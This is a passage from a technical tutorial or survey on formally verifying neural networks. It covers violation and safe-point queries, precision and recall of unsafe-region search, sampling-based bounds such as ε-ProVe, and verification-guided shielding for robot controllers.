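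A sat answer establishes that a bad input exists and very little else. On the toy network, the output on the box [0.5, 0.7] × [0.5, 0.605] never exceeds the threshold of 0.21, and reaches it only along part of the top edge. The violation query is therefore sat, although the bad inputs form a line with no area. If the output at the witness is strictly above the threshold, inputs close enough to it are also bad, because the output of a ReLU network changes continuously. The sat answer doesn't show how close they must be.

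The weak reading also favours large boxes, because if a box contains a violation, so does every box around it. A method that proposed only the whole unit square for the toy network would get one sat answer and a perfect score. The strong reading favours small boxes, because if every point of a box is unsafe, so is every point of any box inside it. A success rate therefore means little without the box sizes.

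### A second query for the strong reading

A verifier can test the strong reading, that every input in a box is bad, by searching the box for an acceptable input. This search is a *safe-point query*, and its output condition for the toy network is y < 0.21. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, use the two queries together. They run the violation query first and stop if it returns unsat, because the whole box is then safe. If it returns sat, they run the safe-point query, where unsat means that the whole box is unsafe and sat means that it is mixed.

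In the Marabou program for box A, only the last bound changes:

```python
net.setUpperBound(y[0], 0.21)   # look for an acceptable output
```

The user should reload the network first. If the old lower bound of 0.21 stayed in place, Marabou would search for an output of exactly 0.21.

Each query can also end in unknown, which gives these combinations:

| Violation query | Safe-point query | Contents of the box | Weak reading | Strong reading |
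|---|---|---|---|---|
| sat | unsat | only unsafe points | true positive | true positive |
| sat | sat | both kinds | true positive | false positive |
| unsat | sat | only safe points | false positive | false positive |
| sat | unknown | at least one unsafe point | true positive | undecided |
| unknown | sat | at least one safe point | undecided | false positive |
| unknown | unknown | not established | undecided | undecided |
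| unsat | unsat | impossible | error | error |

As Marzari and colleagues note, the two queries cannot both be unsat, because any point in the box is either safe or unsafe. If both come back unsat, something is wrong with the queries or the verifier. One possible cause is a lower bound typed above its upper bound, which leaves the box empty. In Roy and colleagues' semantics for VNN-LIB, a query is satisfiable only if some input meets all its assertions, so every query on an empty box is unsat. A user who ran only the violation query could mistake that unsat for a proof of safety.

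The full label needs at most one verifier query, because running the network on any point of the box, such as its centre, answers one of the two queries with sat. The remaining query is the safe-point query if that point is unsafe, and the violation query if it is safe.

On boxes A and B, the first hidden node is always active, and the toy network's output simplifies to y = x2 + min(x1, x2) − 1. It is smallest at the lower left corner and largest at the upper right. Box C needed a case split, worked through above, to show that its output never exceeds 0.2. The three candidates come out as follows:

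| Box | Range of y | Output at the centre | Remaining query | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 to 1 | 0.8, unsafe | safe-point: unsat | wholly unsafe |
| B | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4, unsafe | safe-point: sat | mixed |
| C | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0, safe | violation: unsat | wholly safe |

A search method's *precision* is the share of its proposals that are true positives. The method that proposed these boxes has a precision of two in three under the weak reading and one in three under the strong reading.

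### Splitting a mixed box

For many purposes a mixed box needs no further work. A developer who only wants to know whether the network can fail there already has a witness. Splitting the box is useful when someone needs to know which part is unsafe, for instance to switch to a backup controller there.

Marzari and colleagues cut each mixed box in half and test both halves, repeating this until every piece is wholly safe or wholly unsafe. If the first cut of box B is at x2 = 0.7, the upper half is wholly unsafe because y is at least 0.3 there, while the lower half is still mixed. Cutting the remaining mixed piece at x2 = 0.65, then 0.625, then 0.6125 yields another wholly unsafe piece each time. After these four cuts, wholly unsafe pieces cover 15/16 of box B, and only the strip [0.6, 0.8] × [0.6, 0.6125] remains mixed. The direction of the cut matters, because a first cut at x1 = 0.7 would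 have left both halves mixed.

The fifth cut, at x2 = 0.60625, leaves two mixed pieces, and some mixed piece would remain after any number of further cuts. Most of the border between safe and unsafe inputs in box B runs along the line x2 = 0.605, but near the left edge it follows the diagonal x1 + x2 = 1.21. Finitely many rectangles with sides parallel to the axes cannot exactly fill the area beside a diagonal. The borders in larger networks are usually tilted too, so the procedure needs a stopping rule.

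*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) describes one such rule. Its method, ε-ProVe, uses samples to label boxes as safe, unsafe or unknown, and splits the unknown ones until their sides shrink to a chosen length ε. Any box still unknown at that size stays out of the safe set. Stopping early can therefore make the safe set smaller, but it cannot add an undecided box to it. The same rule works for a set of boxes proved wholly unsafe, so the last strip of box B stays out of that set and keeps the label "mixed".

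A sensible ε is the size below which differences between inputs no longer matter, such as the resolution of the sensor that supplies them. The available computing time may run out before the boxes are that small. Dividing each input into ten intervals produces up to 100,000 boxes for five inputs and up to ten billion for ten.

### Conditions that become several queries

The toy network's unsafe condition was easy to negate because it is a single inequality. The violation of φ3, the ACAS Xu property about a head-on encounter, joins four inequalities with "and". An output is acceptable if it breaks *any* of them, so the negation joins the four reversed inequalities with "or" (De Morgan's law). The safe-point query for φ3 is therefore split into four queries, one for each advisory other than "clear of conflict", and a box violates φ3 at every point only if all four return unsat. For φ5, the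 violation query contains the "or", so the safe-point query is a single list of inequalities.

After such a division, one sat answer settles the whole condition, but three unsat answers and a timeout leave it unknown. The unsat answers may still be useful. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) proposes regions that should be *safe* and runs one query for each wrong label. If some queries return unsat and others time out, the region is still proved safe against the labels whose queries returned unsat. The first query tests the label that scores second-highest at the region's centre, because it is the most likely to give a sat answer.

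Software can handle the negation. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes a compiler that pushes each "not" inwards until it reaches the individual comparisons. For example, it turns the negation of "x ≥ 7 and y < 3" into "x < 7 or y ≥ 3". The compiler translated the ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in about half a second.

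In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues give a smaller example, a network that steers a car in a crosswind. The network receives the current and previous readings of the car's distance from the middle of the road. Its output plus twice the current reading minus the previous one must stay strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. Marabou checks each limit with a separate query, and the property holds only if both return unsat. The compiler also rescales readings from −3.25 to 3.25 metres to network inputs from 0.09375 to 0.90625. If someone made a mistake while rescaling by hand, Marabou could return a correct answer for the wrong input region.

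### Strict inequalities and margins

Negation also turns "at least" into "less than", which is a strict comparison. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows both strict and non-strict comparisons, but Marabou does not support strict ones, according to a comment in the code of the specification tool CAISAR. CAISAR replaces y > c with y ≥ c + ε for some small ε.

The safe-point query y < 0.21 could thus become either y ≤ 0.21 or y ≤ 0.21 − ε. These differ in which answer the user can trust:

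- With y ≤ 0.21, unsat proves that the whole box is unsafe. A sat answer may come from an output of exactly 0.21, which counts as unsafe. This happens on the box [0.7, 0.8] × [0.605, 0.7], where every point is unsafe and the lowest output is exactly 0.21.
- With y ≤ 0.21 − ε, a witness is certainly safe. An unsat answer leaves open whether some outputs lie between 0.21 − ε and 0.21, so it no longer proves the strong reading.

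To prove something by an unsat answer, the user should choose the looser version of the constraint, then check whether the output at any witness meets the exact condition. The same applies to violation queries. If outputs strictly above c are bad, searching for y ≥ c is cautious, whereas an unsat answer for y ≥ c + ε would not rule out violations smaller than ε.

Some users deliberately leave a larger gap. Suppose an engineer wants the toy network's output to stay at least 0.05 below the limit, so any output of 0.16 or more counts as a violation. Box C, with outputs up to 0.2, then changes from a false positive to a true positive, even though the network and the box are the same.

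The engineer might instead call outputs of 0.21 or more bad, outputs of 0.16 or less good, and everything in between borderline. The two queries are then no longer opposites, and both can be unsat. Both are unsat on the box [0.7, 0.8] × [0.59, 0.6], for example, because all outputs there lie between 0.18 and 0.2. The margin can change the labels, so the user needs to choose it before seeing the answers. Otherwise, the user could change a search method's measured precision by choosing a different margin.

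### Timeouts and the precision of a search method

A timeout doesn't show whether the box is safe or unsafe, so "unknown" needs its own label. Counting unknown boxes as safe would mean calling them safe only because the verifier ran out of time, and counting them as unsafe would credit the search method with violations that nobody has found.

Suppose a method proposes 100 regions and Marabou returns 70 sat, 20 unsat and 10 timeouts. If all ten timeouts hide violations, the weak-reading precision is 80%, and if none does, it is 70%. In general, with S sat answers, U unsat answers and T timeouts, precision lies between

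S / (S + U + T) and (S + T) / (S + U + T).

Dropping the timeouts gives a precision of 70 out of 90, or 77.8%, which is right only if violations are as common among the timeouts as among the solved queries. That is doubtful, because Gopinath and colleagues observe that Reluplex, like many SMT-based solvers, usually takes longer on unsatisfiable queries, so safe regions may time out more often. Suppose that 72 of the 100 regions contain a violation, and that 2 of these time out along with 8 of the 28 safe ones. The results would still be 70 sat, 20 unsat and 10 timeouts, but the true precision would be 72%, almost six points below 77.8%.

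The lookahead experiments by Davis and Wu, described above, suggest that such a bias can be large. On the ACAS Xu and handwritten-digit queries, timeouts fell and nearly all the extra answers were unsat. If nearly all ten timeouts in the example were also unsat, the precision would be close to 70%. But the text-classification queries did not follow this pattern, and a violation confined to a tiny corner of a box can also take a long time to find. It is therefore safer to report the range from 70% to 80%.

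A longer time limit or splitting the boxes that timed out may narrow the range. Splitting can help because a sat answer for any piece confirms the weak reading for the whole box.

### Why checking candidates cannot measure recall

*Recall* is the share of all unsafe regions that a search method has found. Unlike precision, which depends only on the boxes the method proposed, recall also depends on the regions the method missed, so it remains unknown even with a correct answer for every candidate. In the toy network, the search missed the unsafe input (0.5, 0.9), which lies in none of the three boxes.

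Measuring recall also requires a unit to count, because unsafe inputs are not already divided into regions. One option is to divide the input domain into equal cells and run the violation query on each. If the unit square is divided into 25 cells with sides of 0.2, seven contain a violation. Boxes A and B are two of these seven, so recall is two in seven, or 29%, under the weak reading. Only two of the seven cells are wholly unsafe, and one of them is box A, so recall is one in two under the strong reading. A finer grid would give different figures, and a full grid is infeasible for a network with many inputs.

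A test that takes less computation can show whether the candidates miss any violations. The user runs the violation query on the whole domain, with the added condition that the input lies outside every candidate box. Unsat proves that the candidates cover all the violations, while sat supplies one that the search method missed. On the toy network the answer is sat, and (0.5, 0.9) is a possible witness. The test shows only whether recall is perfect, not its value, and a query over the whole domain may well time out.

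In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) use ε-ProVe to divide a robot controller's input domain into boxes that are probably safe and boxes that are not, then run Marabou on the boxes labelled *safe*. A sat answer exposes an unsafe region that sampling missed, and they relabel the box. Measuring a search method's recall requires a similar check on the inputs the method did not propose.

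### Three meanings of "false positive"

In this field, "false positive" can refer to three quite different things.

It can mean a false alarm caused by a relaxation, like the output of 0.225 on box C. Marzari and colleagues warn that their counting algorithm can overcount violations if it uses an incomplete verifier.

A search method can propose a box that contains no violation, and an unsat answer establishes that the box contains none.

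A verifier can also find a real counterexample that an expert does not regard as an error, as happened with the ACAS Xu property φ2.

In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues tried to measure how common this third kind is in image classification. The usual robustness property requires the network to give the same label to every image in a small box around a starting image. But some handwritten digits are ambiguous. If a 0 also looks like a 6, a network that changes its answer from 0 to 6 violates the property without making an obvious mistake. Afzal and colleagues count a counterexample as a false positive if an expert would accept the network's label for it.

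One study ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on three networks for each of two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), checking boxes around 1,000 randomly chosen images from each. Because experts could not inspect thousands of images, panels of other neural networks judged the labels instead. A label counted as acceptable if at least three of the nine networks on the MNIST panel, or four of the thirteen on the CIFAR-10 panel, chose it.

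By this measure, Afzal and colleagues report that 6.9% of the MNIST counterexamples and 1.95% of the CIFAR-10 ones were false positives, but each figure comes from only one network and one box size. Across all their results, the rates are 5.7% for MNIST (190 of 3,320) and 3.4% for CIFAR-10 (75 of 2,231).

They then inspected the counterexamples for one network from each collection by hand. On the MNIST network, the panel had called 48 of the 695 counterexamples false positives, but 13 of these were real errors. Of the 647 it had called real errors, 44 were acceptable. The corrected number of false positives was therefore 35 + 44 = 79, or 11.4%, and the panel had recognised only 35 of them. (The paper gives 12.86%, which doesn't fit its figure of 88.63% for real errors.) On the CIFAR-10 network, the corrected false-positive rate was 5.7%.

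Afzal and colleagues conclude that the usual property is too strict, and that it prevents verifiers from declaring a network trustworthy when experts would accept it. To address this, they changed the query so that a counterexample must have a label the panel did not accept for the starting image. The results for the same MNIST network and the same 993 boxes allow a test of their argument:

| Result | Usual property | Panel's labels allowed |
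|---|---|---|
| Proved robust | 294 | 307 |
| Counterexample, real error | 616 | 660 |
| Counterexample, acceptable | 79 | 22 |
| Timeout | 4 | 4 |

The new query reduces the number of boxes with an acceptable counterexample from 79 to 22, but α,β-CROWN proves only 13 more boxes robust, which raises the robust share from 29.6% to 30.9%. The number of real errors grows by 44. More than half of the 79 boxes therefore appear to have contained a real error as well, which α,β-CROWN found once the query excluded the acceptable labels. These boxes were correctly labelled unsafe, even though the first counterexample in each was a false positive. If all 22 remaining acceptable cases are harmless, 35 of the original 695 boxes, about 5%, were wrongly labelled unsafe.

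Afzal and colleagues are right that the usual property flags some acceptable behaviour, but on this network that explains very little of the failure to prove robustness. Their judgement of what is acceptable is also uncertain. They don't report how many people inspected the images or how often those people agreed, and a panel of networks trained on similar data may make the same mistakes as the network being checked.

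An expert's objection to a witness therefore justifies changing the query and rerunning it, but not relabeling the box. The new query also needs checking, because it may cover only part of the box. When specialists gave Gopinath and colleagues a stricter criterion for valid ACAS Xu counterexamples, two of six sat regions became unsat, but the new queries fixed three of the five inputs and so covered only slices of each region.

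## What sampling and counting can say about a region

Moving box C of the toy network up by 0.01, to [0.5, 0.7] × [0.41, 0.61], raises the largest output on the box from 0.2 to 0.22. The violation query and the safe-point query are then both sat, as they are for box B, so both boxes are mixed. However, unsafe points fill 97.5% of box B and only 1.2% of the moved box.

Real networks can differ in the same way. Most of the ACAS Xu networks violate φ2, the property about a distant and much slower intruder, so a verifier returns sat for each of them. When Marzari and colleagues tested these networks on a million random inputs from the property's box, about 0.15% of the inputs violated φ2 for one network and 2.8% for another. That difference would matter to an engineer choosing between the two networks. An engineer designing a backup controller would also need to know where the violations are.

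### Counting violations and listing regions

The counting version of the verification problem, which Marzari and colleagues call #DNN-Verification, is to find how many inputs x satisfy both P(x) and Q(N(x)). A box contains infinitely many real points, so one either rounds the inputs to a fixed number of decimals and counts the grid points that satisfy both conditions, or measures the volume of the region that does. Dividing that count or volume by the total for the box gives the *violation rate*. In one of their examples, 8,951 of the 10,201 grid points in the unit square are violations, a rate of 87.7%. For the toy network on the unit square, the rate by volume is 23.4%.

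The listing version, AllDNN-Verification, is the problem of finding the whole set of safe points, or of unsafe ones, usually as a list of boxes that don't overlap. The halving procedure described above solves both versions on a grid, but it has to call the verifier many times. An exact counter using this method took more than three hours on each of three networks with two inputs and 64 hidden nodes. On similar networks with five or ten inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

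### Why exact answers are out of reach

#P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions something has, where each proposed solution is easy to check. A problem is *#P-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. Such problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, because counting the solutions also shows whether any exist.

Marzari and colleagues show that counting violations is #P-hard by turning a 3-SAT formula into a network whose output is the number of satisfied clauses, as in the NP-completeness proof above. They allow only the inputs 0 and 1, so the network has exactly one violating input for each solution of the formula.

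The proof extends to volumes if each input ranges over [0, 1] and a value above 0.5 counts as "true". Then v − 0.5 represents a variable v, 0.5 − v represents its negation, and the maximum of three such terms represents a clause. The output is the minimum over all clauses. A ReLU network can compute this exactly, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). Cutting every axis at 0.5 divides the box into 2^n cubes, and the output is positive inside a cube exactly when that cube represents a solution. With K solutions the violation rate is K/2^n, so computing the rate would give K. Listing the unsafe regions is at least as hard, because adding up their volumes gives the rate.

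Even deciding whether most inputs are violations can be just as hard. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether a network outputs zero on more than half of a certain finite set of inputs is as hard as deciding whether most assignments satisfy a formula. This holds even for networks three nodes wide.

Despite these results, sampling can still estimate the rate. With about 26,500 uniform samples, the observed share of violations is within one percentage point of the true rate with 99% confidence, however many inputs the network has. Guaranteeing an estimate that is always within a factor of two of the true rate is harder, because it requires distinguishing a rate of zero from a rate of one in a billion, which amounts to answering the violation query.

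CountingProVe, a randomised method from Marzari and colleagues, combines sampling with exact counting. It cuts the box at the median of the violations it has sampled, keeps one side at random, and repeats this until an exact counter can handle what is left. A violation remains after s cuts with probability 2^−s, so multiplying the final count by 2^s gives the right total on average. The method then divides the result by 2^β. By Markov's inequality, a single run overestimates the violation rate with probability at most 2^−β, and the smallest result of t runs does so with probability at most 2^−βt. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the bound for the smallest result is 0.8%. Running the method on the safe points as well gives an upper limit on the violation rate.

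For one network that violates φ2, CountingProVe took four hours to bound the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22%. Sampling a million random inputs gave an estimate of 2.65% in half a second, with a margin of error of about 0.04 percentage points. Plain sampling was clearly the better way to estimate the rate on this benchmark. For φ3, which Reluplex proved on all the networks it checked, CountingProVe returned intervals such as 0% to 2.26%. Such an interval is correct, but it doesn't rule out violations, as an unsat answer would.

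### What violation-free samples show

Suppose that more than a share u of a box is unsafe. A point drawn uniformly from the box is then safe with probability less than 1 − u, and n independent points are all safe with probability less than (1 − u)^n. Setting (1 − u)^n equal to a small δ gives

u = 1 − δ^(1/n), or roughly ln(1/δ) / n.

If n samples from a box contain no violation, the unsafe share of the box is at most u, with confidence 1 − δ. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) shows that n ≥ ln δ / ln R such samples are enough to claim, with that confidence, that at least a share R = 1 − u of the box is safe.

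| Samples, none a violation | Largest unsafe share, 95% confidence | Largest unsafe share, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.69% |
| 3,500 | 0.086% | 0.20% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0007% |

The limit shrinks as n grows, but it never reaches zero. If box C moves up by 0.0051 instead of 0.01, unsafe points fill 0.024% of it, and 3,500 samples miss all of them 44% of the time. Uniform sampling will practically never find a violation in the box [0.5, 0.7] × [0.5, 0.605] from the previous section, because the unsafe points there form a line.

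Violations are also more likely to fill only a small share of a region when the network has many inputs. In a box with 22 inputs, a violation that starts in one corner and extends halfway along every side fills about one part in four million of the box, and 3,500 samples will all miss it 99.9% of the time.

The formula assumes that the samples are independent of the choice of box. If a clustering method draws a box around 1,000 known violations, those points can't be used as evidence that the whole box is unsafe, because the method chose the borders to fit them, so fresh samples are needed. The formula also measures volume, so if real inputs are concentrated in one part of the box, the result is a poor guide to how often violations will occur in use.

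A single violating sample proves the weak reading of a proposed unsafe region, that it contains at least one violation. If every sample violates the property, the strong reading, that every point in the region is a violation, becomes probable but not proved. If no sample violates the property, the region may still contain a violation that sampling missed.

### ε-ProVe step by step

ε-ProVe, introduced above for its stopping rule, applies this kind of test to one box after another:

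1. It adds a layer to the network so that a single output is zero or more when the behaviour is acceptable and negative when it is not. For the toy network, apart from ties, 0.21 − y would do.
2. It draws n points uniformly from the box and records the smallest and largest values of this output.
3. If the smallest value is zero or more, the box goes on the safe list. If the largest is negative, the box goes on the unsafe list. Otherwise, ε-ProVe cuts the box in two and tests both parts.
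4. It stops splitting when the sides reach length ε.

The sampled range of outputs always lies inside the true range, whereas the range from a relaxation always contains the true range. ε-ProVe therefore labels box C correctly without the case split that the relaxation needed. But its mistakes are more dangerous than a relaxation's, because it can list a box as safe when the box contains a violation.

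Marzari and colleagues set R = 99.5% and aim for 99.9% confidence. For one box, the formula above gives n = 1,379. For a list of m boxes, all the tests have to be right at once, so the requirement becomes

(1 − R^n)^m ≥ α, or n ≥ log_R(1 − α^(1/m)),

with α = 0.999. For 10,000 boxes this gives 3,216 samples per box. Marzari and colleagues give 3,250 as sufficient and used 3,500 in their experiments. The resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least 99.9%, every box on the safe list is at least 99.5% safe by volume.

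The theorem takes m to be the length of the longer list. But m should be the number of boxes tested, since a bad box can pass any test, including one on a box that would otherwise have been split. The error matters little here because, with 3,500 samples, the same confidence holds for up to about 41,600 tests. That probably covers the main experiments, where the safe lists had fewer than 3,000 boxes.

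The theorem also guarantees some coverage. If the true safe set divides into boxes whose sides are at least kε, the safe list covers at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of it, where d is the number of inputs. With k = 10 and five inputs, that is only about a third. The guarantee also requires ε^d > 1 − R when the domain has sides of length 1. With R = 99.5% and five inputs, ε must be greater than about 0.35, so the boxes could hardly be split. The experiments allowed up to 18 successive halvings, which leave a box with 1/262,144 of the original volume. Meeting the condition at that size would take about 4.2 million samples per box. The coverage guarantee therefore doesn't apply to these experiments, and the measured results are the only evidence of coverage.

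### How accurate the safe lists were

On three networks with two inputs, ε-ProVe found safe regions covering 78.50%, 43.69% and 31.07% of the domain in less than half a second. An exact count gave 79.1%, 44.46% and 31.72% but took more than three hours for each network. On robot-navigation networks with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe took about a minute, and its coverage was roughly three percentage points below a sampled estimate. On the ACAS Xu networks that violate φ2, it took between 4 and 28 seconds.

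Across all the tests, the safe lists fell short of the reference value by 1.27% on average. That shortfall matters more to someone interested in the unsafe part. On one ACAS Xu network, the safe list covered 97.47% of the domain, while the true safe share, estimated by sampling, was 99.25%. About 70% of the area left off the safe list was therefore safe.

Marzari and colleagues also ran an exact counter on all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had listed as safe for one of the two-input networks. Two of the boxes contained violations, with rates of 0.031% and 0.049%, well within the permitted 0.5%. This is not surprising, because 3,500 samples miss violations of those sizes about 34% and 18% of the time. But a verifier would return sat for both boxes. On two other networks, ε-ProVe declared the whole domain safe, and the verifier VeriNet confirmed both results.

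So a box on the safe list is only probably safe, and a violation query can still determine whether it contains a violation. Corsi and colleagues run this query with Marabou in the shielding study mentioned above. A box on the unsafe list certainly contains a violation, because sampling found one there, but it is only probably unsafe throughout.

### Bounding a region from inside and outside

The *preimage* of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it. The preimage of the unsafe outputs is the full unsafe region. Linear bounds like those in the relaxation can give a set that is guaranteed to contain this region, or one that is guaranteed to lie inside it.

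Box B shows how. Its first hidden node is always active, so h1 = x1 + x2 − 1, and the triangle inequalities place h2 between 0 and 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.1. This gives a lower and an upper limit on the output:

0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1.1 ≤ y ≤ x1 + x2 − 1

Every input where the lower limit is at least 0.21 is unsafe. These inputs fill 80% of the box and form an *inner* approximation of the unsafe region. Inputs where the upper limit is below 0.21 are all safe, and removing them leaves an *outer* approximation that fills 99.9% of the box. The unsafe region actually fills 97.5% of the box, and splitting the box would bring the two approximations closer together.

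PREMAP, a preimage method that Marzari, Bicego and colleagues used for comparison, uses sound bounds, so every point in its inner approximation has the required output. Checking those points with a verifier would only confirm this. PREMAP uses sampling to estimate how much of the preimage it has covered, so the coverage figure is less certain than the regions themselves.

RF-ProVe gives up that certainty to get fewer boxes and shorter running times. It labels 20,000 random inputs and trains a collection of decision trees on them. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, and RF-ProVe keeps those in which all the training points have the required output. It then draws fresh samples from each box and discards the box if any sample lacks that output. On two of three control tasks, this check reduced the share of the returned boxes' volume that was wrong from about 3.5% to 0.3%. RF-ProVe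 skips the check when a box already holds enough training points, which weakens the guarantee because those points were used to choose the box.

The table gives results for VCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend, and Dubinsrejoin, a control task from an aerospace benchmark. Coverage is the share of the preimage that each method found, and error is the share of wrong points in the regions it returned.

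| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| Dubinsrejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

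On VCAS, PREMAP produced proved regions in less than 13 seconds, so there is little reason to settle for probable ones. The case for RF-ProVe is stronger on the harder task, where PREMAP and ε-ProVe both missed the 90% coverage target. RF-ProVe's regions are only probable, but there are just 136 of them, so running a complete verifier on each is realistic.

### Sampling to choose the boxes, sound bounds to label them

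A method can use samples to guide its search without basing its conclusions on them. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate how likely a network is to behave safely when its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, as they might with sensor noise. They sample the input space, concentrating on points whose outputs are close to the safety limit, and fit a regression tree that divides the space into boxes along the apparent border between safe and unsafe inputs. They then use CROWN, a sound bounding method, to label each box safe, unsafe or undecided, and repeatedly split the undecided box with the highest probability.

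A badly placed cut makes the analysis slower but cannot produce a wrong label. The probabilities of the safe boxes add up to a lower limit on the probability of safe behaviour, and subtracting the total probability of the unsafe boxes from 1 gives an upper limit. Because these limits take the input distribution into account, they indicate how often a violation should occur if that distribution is realistic, which a violation rate by volume does not.

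On nine ACAS Xu networks, the two limits were between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points apart after at most six and a half minutes of parallel computation. Ordinary branch and bound timed out after two hours on all nine. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap ranged from 8 to 65 points, so in the worst case the method left most of the probability undecided.

The safe and unsafe boxes, which Li and colleagues call *probabilistic hulls*, are already proved, so a verifier can only provide an independent check of them. It can still help with the undecided boxes. For one ACAS Xu network, the limits on the probability of safety were 92.3% and 97.2%, so violations exist and have a probability of at least 2.8%. For two others, the upper limit was 100% to six decimal places, which leaves open whether there are any violations. Querying the undecided boxes for violations could settle that.

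### Listing every counterexample region

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer) presents Mosaic, which lists regions that together contain every violation. Mosaic is designed for conditions that involve polynomials, such as a braking distance that grows with the square of the speed. Verifiers like Marabou accept only linear conditions, so Mosaic first bounds the polynomials above and below with linear functions, then splits the problem into linear queries.

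When a verifier finds a counterexample to one of these queries, Mosaic records which ReLUs are active there. All inputs with the same pattern of active and inactive ReLUs form a *linear region*, on which the network reduces to a single linear formula. An SMT solver can then check the original polynomial condition on that formula instead of the full network. Mosaic drops the region if the counterexample came only from the straight-line approximation, and keeps it otherwise. It repeats this until no counterexamples remain outside the regions it has examined.

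Box B of the toy network contains two linear regions, one on each side of the diagonal x1 = x2. Mosaic would list both, because both contain violations. Neither is wholly unsafe, but the linear formula on each gives the unsafe part, which is x1 + x2 ≥ 1.21 where x2 is larger and x2 ≥ 0.605 where x1 is larger. These two polygons follow the unsafe area's border exactly, which a finite list of boxes cannot do.

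Teuber and colleagues applied Mosaic to eight VCAS networks, each with 270 ReLUs, for encounters with an intruder in level flight. They proved two networks safe in about 20 minutes each. For each of the other six, Mosaic produced a complete list of between 5,259 and 49,428 regions in 3.7 to 5.5 hours. Finding the first counterexample took between about two minutes and an hour and a half. A longer list may not mean a larger unsafe volume, because the number of regions depends on how finely the ReLUs divide the input space.

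That division also limits the method, because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that even counting the regions is #P-hard for networks with a single hidden layer.

Each region that Mosaic keeps is a proved true positive under the weak reading, and the complete list shows that the rest of the domain contains no violations. Another verifier could check these results independently but would not settle anything new. For networks small enough to allow it, such a list can also be used to measure a search method's recall, which checking candidates alone cannot do.

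## Studies that checked proposed regions with a verifier

Several research groups have run a verifier on regions picked out by sampling, clustering or hand-written rules. Most of the networks were small controllers for robots or aircraft. The groups differed in how fully they reported the queries that did not finish.

### Verification-guided shielding

A *shield* is a separate program that checks each action a controller chooses and replaces any that would break a safety rule. It has to run at every step, which is slow. Corsi and colleagues wanted to switch it off wherever the network is provably safe on its own.

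Their main test was Particle World, a simulated task in which an agent crosses a small arena to a target without hitting anything. The network has eight inputs: the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of four directions, the agent's two coordinates and the target's two coordinates. Two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs lead to four outputs, one for each direction. The agent moves in the direction with the highest output, and the length of its step is 0.055 times that output. An output of 0.8 therefore gives a step of 0.044, which is a violation if the obstacle in that direction is closer than 0.044. For a move to the right, the violation query looks for an input in the box with

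y_right ≥ y_left, y_up and y_down, and 0.055 · y_right > d_right

where d_right is the measured distance to the right. Three similar queries cover the other directions.

Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents and selected the five best, which reached the target in 91% to 97% of trials and never collided in 100 trials. However, the violation query over the whole input domain was sat for all five. The two results are compatible because 100 trials without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to 3%. In a separate comparison, the same five policies collided at rates between 0.21% and 0.62% when they ran without a shield.

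To find out where the shield was needed, they labelled boxes safe or unsafe with ε-ProVe, then rechecked the safe ones with Marabou. They did not recheck the unsafe boxes, because sampling had already found a violation in each. For each policy, ε-ProVe took between four and eight minutes, while the Marabou stage took about two hours on average. They used a cluster with 160 processors and gave each query one processor and a three-hour limit.

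Corsi and colleagues don't report what share of "safe" boxes Marabou moved to the unsafe set, which would be the most useful number for judging ε-ProVe. They also don't say whether any query reached the three-hour limit. This matters for the safety guarantee because their published pseudocode removes a box from the safe set only if the answer is sat. A box whose query timed out would stay in the safe set, and the shield would stay off there without a proof. Moving such boxes to the unsafe set would fix this but require some extra computation.

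The queries may also have been slightly too lenient, because Corsi and colleagues typically counted a violation only if the wrong action won by at least a given margin. An unsat answer therefore doesn't rule out wins by less than that margin.

After the Marabou stage, the unsafe set held about 60,000 boxes on average, and checking the current input against them at every step would have been slow. A clustering step therefore merged neighbouring boxes into larger ones. Each merged box still contains a violation, so it remains a true positive under the weak reading, but it also includes safe inputs that lay between the original boxes. The only effect of including them is that the shield runs more often than necessary, so they cannot make the robot less safe.

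| Task | Shield | Steps with the shield on | Running time compared with no shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | always on | 100% | 31–40 times |
| Particle World | guided by regions | 29–45% | 13–22 times |
| Mapless Navigation | always on | 100% | 4.4–4.8 times |
| Mapless Navigation | guided by regions | 1–62% | 1.5–3.6 times |

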